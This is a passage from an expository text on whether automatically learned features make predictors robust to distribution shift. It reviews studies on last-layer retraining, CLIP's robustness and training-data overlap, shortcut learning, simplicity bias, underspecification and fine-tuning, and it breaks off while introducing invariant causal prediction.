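Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) give the classic version of the claim in *Representation Learning*, where "representation" means a set of features. They note that choosing features by hand takes a lot of labour, and they assume that data come from several underlying factors, which good features separate. In a photograph, these factors might be the object, its position and the lighting. What a network learns about one factor should then hold for many combinations of the others, so a network that has separated shape from lighting could recognise a chair in unfamiliar light.

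They also assume that the factors behind the inputs explain much of the outcome, which would let a network learn useful features from unlabelled data. They hypothesise that learned features therefore have an advantage when a predictor moves to a new task or new inputs. As evidence, they cite two 2011 competitions on transferring knowledge between tasks, both won by representation-learning methods. For new inputs, they assume that the target stays the same, so the hypothesis applies to something like covariate shift, not concept shift.

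Later versions of the argument put more weight on the breadth of the training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is an image network that OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. The researchers conclude that large-scale pretraining for no particular task promotes more robust systems. A 2020 IMF paper applied feature extraction to economics to find crisis regimes.

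### Four premises

The claim that automatic feature extraction softens the damage from distribution shift depends on four premises, each of which evidence could refute.

1. **The learned features contain the information needed in the new regime.** This is false if a predictor that uses these features still does badly after training on plenty of labelled cases from the new regime.
2. **The trained predictor relies on that information.** This is false if the features contain the information but the predictor gives more weight to something else, and fails as a result.
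3. **The relation between that information and the outcome survives the change.** This is false if the same feature values call for a different prediction in the new regime.
4. **Hand-chosen features do worse.** This is false if a predictor with hand-chosen features, trained on the same records, is at least as accurate after the change.

The first three premises imply that the predictor stays accurate. The fourth is needed to attribute that accuracy to automatic extraction, because features chosen by an analyst might have worked just as well. All four can hold for one change in the environment and fail for another. The first three can also hold partly, for instance when the features contain only some of the needed information.

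Out-of-distribution accuracy alone can't test the first premise, because a network can mislabel a photograph either when its features lack the necessary information or when its last layer gives that information too little weight.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use a simple method. One of their tests is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which researchers pasted water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. In 95 per cent of the training pictures the background matches the bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a mismatch, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has just 56 pictures. The method has four steps:

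1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training pictures.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that a given picture always produces the same features.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to a small set of pictures in which all four combinations are equally common.
4. Measure accuracy on separate test pictures for each combination, and compare the worst one with its accuracy before the refit.

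Suppose that the network has only two features, one for the bird and one for the background, and that each is +1 for water and −1 for land. Ordinary training might produce the score

1 × bird + 2 × background,

with the answer "water bird" if the score is positive. A water bird in a forest then gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. In the balanced pictures the background says nothing about the bird, so the new last layer might use 3 × bird + 0 × background. The same water bird now gets a score of 3, which is right.

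The refit changes only the weights. If the network had no bird feature, a water bird in a forest and a land bird in a forest would produce the same features, and no choice of weights could separate them. When accuracy on new pictures recovers after the refit, the features must already have contained the information.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied the method to two image tasks and two text tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

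| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond or not, in photos of celebrities | Sex | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
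| Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On the image tasks, refitting the last layer worked about as well as Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. Average accuracy fell because the misleading feature is informative in a population like the training data.

A more extreme version of Waterbirds had no mismatched training pictures. The network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4 per cent, but it rose to 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5 per cent. So the first network could recognise the birds almost as well as the second, although the background in its training pictures predicted the label as well as the bird did.

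The Waterbirds network, however, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so some of the information probably came from pretraining and not from the misleading pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. In training, the digit matched the correct label in 95, 99 or 100 per cent of images. At 95 and 99 per cent, a new last layer could recover the label of the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

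At 100 per cent, the result depended on how hard the bottom half was to classify. When the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, the refit still recovered most of the information, even though the original network had been wrong on every image in its worst group. The refit did not restore high accuracy when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to distinguish than a 0 and a 1.

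A failed refit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the last layer computes only a weighted sum and the features could contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Refitting can also succeed only partly. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer on images with altered textures. When shape and texture pointed to different labels, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21 to 34 per cent. A network trained entirely on the altered images followed shape in 81 per cent of cases.

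### Features learned without labels

When digits predict the label perfectly, a network can fail to learn about cars and trucks. Once it has learned to use the digit, its error on the labels is almost zero, so in ordinary training a second feature can barely reduce it further. Training without labels avoids this particular weakness because the network has to learn to represent the image itself.

*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary supervised training with two such approaches. Self-supervised methods alter an image in two ways, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and train the network to give both versions similar features. Autoencoders learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from that list. The researchers then froze the trained features and fitted a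 new last layer to a small amount of data from the new environment. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three self-supervised methods and three or four autoencoders. For the satellite images, the figure is accuracy on the worst group.

| Task | Self-supervised | Autoencoder | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane, next to a digit that always matched in training | 86.1 | 79.9 | 51.5 |
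| Shape of a figure whose colour always matched in training | 82.7 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Cancer in tissue scans from another hospital | 89.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with labels tied to hospitals in training | 80.9 | 83.1 | 73.4 |
| Type of site in satellite images | 29.6 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
| The same, with labels tied to regions in training | 26.9 | 18.3 | 25.7 |

The first row agrees with the experiment on cars and trucks. The supervised features were no better than guessing, which would be right half the time, at telling cars from planes, while the self-supervised features contained most of the information needed. The self-supervised features' advantage was much smaller on realistic data. Supervised features were the best on the original satellite images, and the three approaches were within about 3 points of each other on the tissue scans. When Shi and colleagues tied the labels to hospitals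 or regions, the supervised features lost the most accuracy, but repeated runs on the tissue scans varied by several points, so the exact gaps there are uncertain.

Refitting the last layer also accounts for the entire advantage in the first row. With their original last layers, all three approaches were right about 51 per cent of the time. The self-supervised network contained the information about cars and planes, but its original last layer relied on the digit, as the supervised network's did. A practitioner without labelled data from the new environment would have gained nothing from the better features.

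### Pretraining across different shifts

Most networks in practice start from pretrained weights. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods, including pretraining on ImageNet, on six image datasets. They describe each image by attributes. In one dataset these are the shape and colour of a figure, and the task is to predict the shape. They then created three kinds of shift:

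- In a spurious correlation, colour goes with shape in training but not in the test.
- In low-data drift, some colours are rare in training but common in the test.
- In unseen data shift, some colours appear only in the test.

Pretraining worked best on low-data drift and, together with standard image alterations, was the most consistent method for unseen attribute values. It usually helped under spurious correlation too, but the best method there was training a second network to redraw each image with a different attribute, such as a different colour. No method was best across all datasets and shifts, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to choose one in advance.

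Their test is favourable to learned features in one respect, because only the mix of attributes changes. The process that turns attributes into images stays fixed, so a square remains a square in every environment. The results support the first premise for changes in the inputs, but they can't show whether pretrained features would contain what a predictor needs after the outcomes themselves change.

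### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP became the main example of robustness through broad pretraining. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that an image's features are similar to those of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other images' captions. To label a photograph, the user supplies a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP returns the label whose text features are closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the task.

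Earlier networks trained on ImageNet photographs did much worse on images that differed from those photographs. One standard network made five times as many mistakes on seven tests of such images as on ImageNet. The tests included sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these tests by up to 75 per cent.

Researchers usually measure this gain as effective robustness, which allows for the fact that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere:

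effective robustness = new accuracy − β(old accuracy),

where β(old accuracy) is the new accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet network with the same old accuracy. On a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, for example, ordinary networks lose about 12 points. If a network scores 75 per cent on the original and 69 per cent on the new version, its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

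Radford and colleagues also kept CLIP's features fixed and fitted a new last layer to ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the other tests fell slightly, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. *Interpreting CLIP*, a later study of the same shifts, finds that networks fine-tuned on ImageNet keep more of this robustness. Fitting a new last layer did not change the features, so CLIP must still have contained the information that made it robust.

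Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for where that information came from: the number of images, their variety, the text used in training, the text phrases used at test time, and the loss function. Earlier work had shown that using fewer images from the same source lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the role of text, they found the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. Networks trained on these pictures with the captions were no more robust than networks trained on them with ordinary labels.

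Fang and colleagues then ran the opposite test on about 15 million varied Flickr pictures. They trained one network on the images alone, then on simple labels for 11 per cent of them. It reached 35.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 per cent of a CLIP network trained on the same pictures with full captions. The phrases and the loss function also made little difference, so they attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the variety of its training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that networks trained on any of several broad web datasets were robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not.

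Varied training data could help in two different ways. A network might learn from varied photographs what makes a dog a dog, and so extrapolate to a new kind of input, recognising a dog in a sketch without having trained on sketches. Or the web data might contain plenty of sketches, in which case the training data have wider support and sketches were never out of distribution for the network.

### Removing the familiar images

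Exact copies of test images in CLIP's training data explain very little of its accuracy. Radford and colleagues looked for such copies across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2 per cent, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But a training set with no exact copies can still contain thousands of sketches similar to those in a test set.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed similar images as well. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and dropped near-duplicates to leave about 200 million. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set for CLIP that was no more similar to the test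 sketches than ImageNet was.

Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14 per cent. The researchers concluded that similar images were not the main reason for CLIP's performance, but noted that many sketches of other things remained. For a test sketch of a dog, the training data could still include sketches of cats, and CLIP might have combined what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about dogs.

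A year later, some of the same researchers removed this possibility in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used part of them to train classifiers that could sort the rest. At least 6.4 per cent of the images left in one of the 2023 training sets were renditions. They then trained new CLIP networks on 57 million images each. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind.

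| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Adding renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy, as the last row shows, so the filter is unlikely to have done the damage by removing other useful images. More natural images did not solve the problem either. At training-set sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, networks trained only on natural images reached about 40 per cent of the accuracy of networks trained on both natural images and renditions on most tests of renditions.

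Mayilvahanan and colleagues seem to go a little too far in calling the apparent generalisation of web-trained networks an illusion. An accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above guessing when there are hundreds of possible labels, and networks that had learned from more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some of the information does carry over from photographs to drawings. But the classifier that selected the 57 million natural images was right only about 98 per cent of the time, so perhaps a million of them were something else, and stray renditions may account for part of the 17.8 per cent.

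The low score also does not show how much information the features contain. All these figures are for zero-shot classification, which can fail to match images with the right phrases even if the image features are good. To test the first premise directly, someone would have to freeze the features of the network trained only on natural images, refit a last layer on labelled renditions and measure how much accuracy returned. Likewise, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data, was 88 per cent, lower than that of a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. This is a failure of the complete predictor and not necessarily of its features.

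### Extrapolation or wider support

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studies how much each additional style of image contributes. The researchers trained networks on captioned ImageNet pictures, added images in other styles, and tested the networks on classes they had not seen in the test style. With natural images only, accuracy was 34.1 per cent on paintings, 19.5 per cent on sketches and 0.8 per cent on Quickdraw images, which are very rough doodles. Adding more styles generally helped, but the benefit depended on which styles were added. Clip art and paintings considerably improved accuracy on sketches, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly reduced it. Even the networks with the most varied training were less accurate than one trained on images similar to those in the test.

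Broad pretraining therefore seems to help partly because models can extrapolate a moderate distance, more easily from photographs to paintings than to doodles, and partly because the training data includes more kinds of images. Consistent with this, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP is not robust to artificially altered test images, and suggests that overlap with the training data may explain part of its robustness to natural changes.

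The distinction hardly matters for many uses, such as sorting customers' drawings, where a company benefits from a network that has already learned from millions of drawings. It matters a great deal for shocks, because the data may not contain the new behavior. No web data from 2019 contained the shopping habits of March 2020, so broader training data could have helped only to the extent that earlier shortages were similar.

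These networks were small and old by 2026, and developers now train on far larger and more varied data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales because it was so stable between 4 million and 57 million images, but this is also an extrapolation. It is becoming harder to check, because outsiders could filter the public LAION dataset, but the companies behind the leading models seldom publish their training data. A network with broader training data can look better at extrapolation only because fewer of the available tests are new to it.

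### What the raw input leaves out

Learned features can't contain information about a case that is missing from the raw input, however good the training. A network computes its features from the input, z = g(x), so two cases with the same input have the same features. Any predictor h that uses these features is also a function of the input, h(g(x)), so the lowest possible error with the features can't be below the lowest possible error with the raw input.

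Suppose two grocery stores have identical sales records this morning, but a warehouse has cancelled a delivery to one of them. A network that receives only the sales records has to make the same forecast for both. Pretraining can teach the network general knowledge, such as that cancelled deliveries lead to empty shelves, but not that this particular delivery was cancelled.

This limit is easy to overlook in experiments with images, because images usually contain what a person would need to label them. A loan application may not contain enough information to predict repayment, which also depends on events that have not happened yet. With automatic extraction, the lender does not have to define every feature, but someone still has to decide, before the change, what to record.

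## Whether the trained predictor relies on stable features

The second premise of the argument for learned features is that the trained predictor relies on the features needed in a new environment. Ordinary training gives little reason to expect this, because it chooses weights only by how well the output fits past data. A network can compute a feature it will need and still give it too little weight, as the Waterbirds network did with the birds.

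### One stable and one spurious feature

Suppose a predictor has two features, each pointing to "yes" or "no". The stable feature is right in 80 per cent of cases in both regimes. The spurious feature is right in 95 per cent of cases in the old regime and 30 per cent in the new one. The two outcomes are equally common and the features' errors are independent. The table gives the percentage of cases.

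| | Old regime | New regime |
|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 76 | 24 |
| Only the spurious feature right | 19 | 6 |
| Only the stable feature right | 4 | 56 |
| Both features wrong | 1 | 14 |

When the features disagree in the old regime, the spurious one is right 19 times for every 4 times the stable one is. The best predictor for that regime therefore always follows the spurious feature and is right in 76 + 19 = 95 per cent of cases. In the new regime, it is right in only 24 + 6 = 30 per cent. A predictor that followed the stable feature would be right in 80 per cent of cases in both regimes, but it would score 15 points lower than the first predictor on held-out records from the old regime.

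Training worked as intended. Empirical risk minimisation found the best predictor for the old regime, and more records from that regime would not change it. An ordinary last layer would produce this predictor by weighting each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(95/5) = 2.9 for the spurious feature and ln(80/20) = 1.4 for the stable one.

Having more stable features helps. Three independent stable features of the same quality have a combined weight of 4.2, so they outweigh the spurious feature when all three oppose it. Accuracy then falls from 96.8 to 65.6 per cent when the environment changes, instead of from 95 to 30. This slightly favours automatic extraction, which produces many features, although real features are often wrong in the same cases. A majority vote of the three stable features alone would be 89.6 per cent accurate in both regimes.

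*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another team's report that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks may reflect knowledge that the photograph doesn't contain, so the best predictor for those records has to use them. In real use, the network would receive photographs taken before any doctor had marked the skin.

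### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on other data. The paper illustrates this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy drops to chance when the researchers change the positions, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

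At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: one uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A held-out test can't distinguish between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. People who leave the features to training therefore still influence them through the design of the network.

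In a less artificial case, a network detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that system's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets rarely remove such shortcuts, because the bias in how people collect the data remains.

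Their article collects failures from many fields, so it can't establish how much of the usual loss of accuracy comes from shortcuts. It also doesn't explain why the network learned position when shape would have worked just as well on the training pictures.

### A preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, suggest that training favours the simplest feature. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by that feature alone. A feature that needs only a single threshold is the simplest possible, while one on which the two classes alternate in seven bands is much more complex.

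In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 images that each joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car or a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck. To find out which half the networks used, they shuffled one half among the test images so that it no longer had any relation to the label. Four standard types of network did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled. Shuffling the vehicles affected neither their accuracy nor their confidence, although a network trained on the vehicles alone was right in 95.4 per cent of cases. The two-part images in the last-layer experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues follow the same design.

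This experiment doesn't fully separate simplicity from accuracy. The digits allowed perfect predictions and the vehicles slightly less accurate ones, so relying on the digits was also the best policy for the training data. A second experiment separates them better, because the simple feature was right in only 95 per cent of cases, while each of the complex features was always right. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on held-out data. After the researchers removed it, the same networks reached 100 per cent with the same number of examples.

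The networks with the simple feature scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on their training data. They apparently memorised most of the cases that the simple feature got wrong instead of learning a complex feature that would have explained them. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

Shah and colleagues built these datasets for this purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm when one group is harder for a model to learn than another, even if the data are balanced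 and have no obvious shortcut.

A preference for simple features is harmful after a shift only if the spurious features are simpler than the stable ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that they are. This is plausible for a grassy background behind a cow, but in other tasks the stable feature may be the simpler one, and the same preference would then protect the predictor. A network may also compute a feature that its output ignores. In images made of two halves, refitting the last layer often recovered the half that the output had neglected.

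### Feature contamination

Networks can also fail because they learn a feature that never predicted the outcome. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) traces this to how a typical neuron works. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero when the sum is negative. During training, only examples that make the sum positive can change its weights.

Suppose that a network learns to distinguish cows from horses in photographs all taken on sunny days, so the light carries no information about the animal. By chance, one neuron responds slightly more to cows at the start, and training strengthens this until the neuron is active almost only for cows. Each update then adds to the neuron's weights a little of whatever the cow photographs have in common, including sunlight. In a linear network, the horse photographs would subtract the same amount of sunlight,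 but here they subtract almost none because the neuron is rarely active for horses.

The neuron might end up computing

max(0, animal + 0.8 × light),

where animal is 1 for a cow and −1 for a horse, and light is 1 on a sunny day. On sunny days the output is 1.8 for a cow and 0 for a horse. In night photographs with a light value of −1.5, it is 0 for both, so the neuron no longer carries any information about the animal. A neuron that responds to horses stops working for the same reason.

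Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the stable features predict the label perfectly and the background has no correlation with it. In their model, the network's error on held-out data approaches zero, but its error after the shift stays large. A linear network avoids the effect. The proof covers two-layer networks trained from scratch and a severe shift that reverses the sign of the background features. Because the background is uncorrelated with the label, methods that search the training data for spurious correlations would find nothing to remove.

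Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn good features by copying them. They took CLIP and other robust pretrained networks as teachers and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce the teachers' features for each training image. They then fitted a last layer to each network and compared students with teachers on eight datasets. The students were about as accurate as their teachers in-distribution. But on the shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers, and did even worse on wildlife photographs and on a collection of images in different styles.

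Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the remaining gap, because a student that copies its teacher's features should copy the teacher's spurious correlations too. That is persuasive, but gaps in the students' training data seem a simpler explanation than contamination. The students copied the teacher's features only on ordinary photographs, so nothing in their training determined what they should compute for a sketch. Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that CLIP succeeds because it has trained on similar images, citing the experiment that removed the closest matches from its training data. But CLIP lost much of its accuracy when researchers later removed sketches and paintings as well, which makes this objection much weaker.

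More direct evidence comes from photographs padded with red pixels unrelated to the label. A network trained on these photographs learned visibly different colour features from one trained on the originals. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that broad pretraining makes unrelated features easier to separate instead of removing them.

### Underspecification

In the two-feature example, the spurious feature was right in 95 per cent of old cases, more often than the stable one. If it had been right in only 80 per cent, a predictor that followed it whenever the two features disagreed would have had the same held-out accuracy as one that followed the stable feature. In the new regime, the first predictor would still be right in 30 per cent of cases and the second in 80 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well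 on held-out data. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

Underspecification also occurs without neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate only this difference from the early data. A transmission rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days. Even perfect data from the first weeks wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but by the model's equations, about 15 per cent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second.

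For images, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet with different random starting points. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that another team had pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

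| Test images | Standard network | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The standard networks had practically identical scores on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically differ by about 11 points. The average network lost 56 points on pixelated images, so the random start accounts for only a small part of the drop, and even the best of the 50 would still have done much worse than on ordinary images.

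Models that are about equally accurate can rely on gender as a shortcut to very different degrees. Researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, differing only in their random starting points, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then compared the ratings for pairs such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with the ratings when the second sentence was about a man. Across the versions, the correlation between a profession's rated similarity to "woman" and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

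Predictors with hand-chosen features can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from British genetic data. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so each predictor used a different representative from each cluster of such variants. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied widely on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

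Underspecification is easier to fix than a real conflict between the regimes, because there may be a predictor that stays accurate when the environment changes and is no less accurate on held-out data. But finding it requires knowing which changes to test for.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Pretraining may supply stable features that later training distorts. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses this for linear networks that start with good features and then face a large shift. It proves that linear probing, which fits only the last layer, has lower error after the shift than full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer, although fine-tuning has lower error in-distribution.

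A small example shows how the damage occurs. Suppose that a grocery chain forecasts how many cartons of milk it needs with the formula

v × (a × store orders + b × online orders),

and that every order contains one carton. Pretraining has correctly set a and b to 1, so the chain only has to learn that v is 1 as well. But its own records contain nothing except store orders.

Full fine-tuning from v = 0 adjusts v and a together in small steps until v × a = 1, with v at about 0.79 and a at about 1.27. The weight b stays at 1 because no record includes an online order. The predictor is perfect on the old records, but if customers start to order online, its forecast for those orders is 21 per cent too low. With linear probing, a stays at 1 and v rises to 1, so the forecast is right for both kinds of order.

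The remedy is to fit the last layer first and fine-tune afterwards. In the milk example, the error is already zero when fine-tuning starts, so no weights change. With real data, some error remains after the first step, and fine-tuning can then reduce it while changing the features less than it would without that step. In the paper's analysis, this order of training can reduce the tradeoff between accuracy before the shift and accuracy after it.

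Even when the features are protected, the last layer can rely on the wrong ones. This apparently happened when OpenAI's researchers refitted CLIP's last layer to ImageNet.

### Accuracy on the line

The networks that are most accurate on old data are often also the most accurate after a shift. If their better accuracy on old data came mostly from spurious features, they should do especially badly after the shift. John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues named this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). If you plot each network's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data, the points often lie close to a rising line. They found this for variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, across many types of network and amounts of training. The measure of effective robustness depends on the same pattern, since it compares a network with the line.

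*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that if a line closely fits the networks' accuracies on the old and new data, researchers can use it to predict a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old. Even when the line rises, the networks can be far less accurate on the new data than on the old.

The table of ImageNet tests fits the pattern. The larger pretrained network was 10 points better on held-out images and 26 points better on ObjectNet. Among the 50 copies of the standard network, held-out accuracy was only weakly related to accuracy on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.22 that could easily be due to chance. These findings are compatible because the copies' held-out scores differed about as much as random error would produce, which left almost no real difference to correlate with ObjectNet accuracy. Held-out accuracy can therefore distinguish a much better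 network from a worse one even if it can't rank networks that are nearly equal.

A rising line is encouraging but indirect evidence for the second premise. It suggests that whatever makes networks more accurate on the old data also helps them make better use of features that remain predictive after the shift. The networks may still rely on spurious features too, and could be more accurate after the shift if they did not.

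### When the relation is weak or reversed

Miller, Taori and colleagues found that the relation was weaker on tissue scans from different hospitals and on some artificially altered images. Liu and colleagues found that it was also weak in the tabular data they examined, wherever concept shift dominated.

The two-feature example from the start of this section suggests why both patterns occur. Suppose three networks use both the stable and the spurious feature. They differ in how often they can read an image at all, and they guess when they can't. They also differ in how often they follow the spurious feature when the two features disagree. All figures are percentages.

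| Network | Images it can read | Disagreements in which it follows the spurious feature | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 83 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 66.5 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 92 | 40 |

A and B differ in general ability, so the stronger network does better on both old and new data. A and C differ in which feature they follow, and the one that does better on old data does much worse on new data. If we plotted performance on new data against performance on old data, networks like A and B would form a rising line and networks like A and C a falling one. Large comparisons of image networks probably contain more differences in general ability than in which feature the networks follow, because they include weak and strong designs and short and long training.

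Holzinger and Colletti propose that the most informative features lose their value first, which could explain some reversals over time. Besides the school portraits, they tested this idea on Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, predicting the star rating from the text. Within the training period, networks that process the words in order had an average squared error as low as 0.68, compared with about 0.76 for networks that average the words and ignore their order. On later reviews, the error rose by up to 0.13 for the order-sensitive recurrent networks and by less than 0.09 for the averaging networks.

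Holzinger and Colletti conclude that accuracy within a period neither guarantees nor predicts robustness over time. Their figures support this better for how much accuracy the networks lost than for how accurate they ended up. On later reviews, the recurrent networks' error reached about 0.82, still slightly below the simpler networks' error of roughly 0.84. The simpler networks did better only on reviews from far in the future. On the school portraits, too, the leading networks lost their advantage only in the most distant years, when every network performed close to chance.

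A practitioner choosing between networks like A and C will pick the wrong one by testing them on the old records, however many there are. Testing them on fifty labelled cases from the new regime would usually identify the better network, because their accuracy differs by 30 points there.

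## Whether the relation between features and outcome survives the change

The third premise of the argument for learned features is that the relation between the needed information and the outcome is the same after the change as before. If that relation changes, a predictor can fail even when it relies on exactly the feature an expert would have picked. Data from before the change can't confirm the premise, but we have better reason to expect it to hold for some relations than for others.

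### Causes and effects as features

Suppose an ice-cream maker estimates daily sales in a park from the temperature and the number of wrappers in the bins. People buy about 10 ice creams per degree, or about 200 on a 20-degree day, and nearly all the wrappers end up in the bins. Estimates from temperature are typically off by 30 ice creams and estimates from wrappers by 10, so a model trained in the ordinary way would rely mostly on the wrappers.

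If the park then removes half its bins and the count halves, the estimate from wrappers will be about 100 too low. The estimate from temperature will be as good as before, because temperature is a cause of sales and people still respond to it the same way.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give the general form of this argument. They write the outcome as

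Y = g(direct causes of Y, noise),

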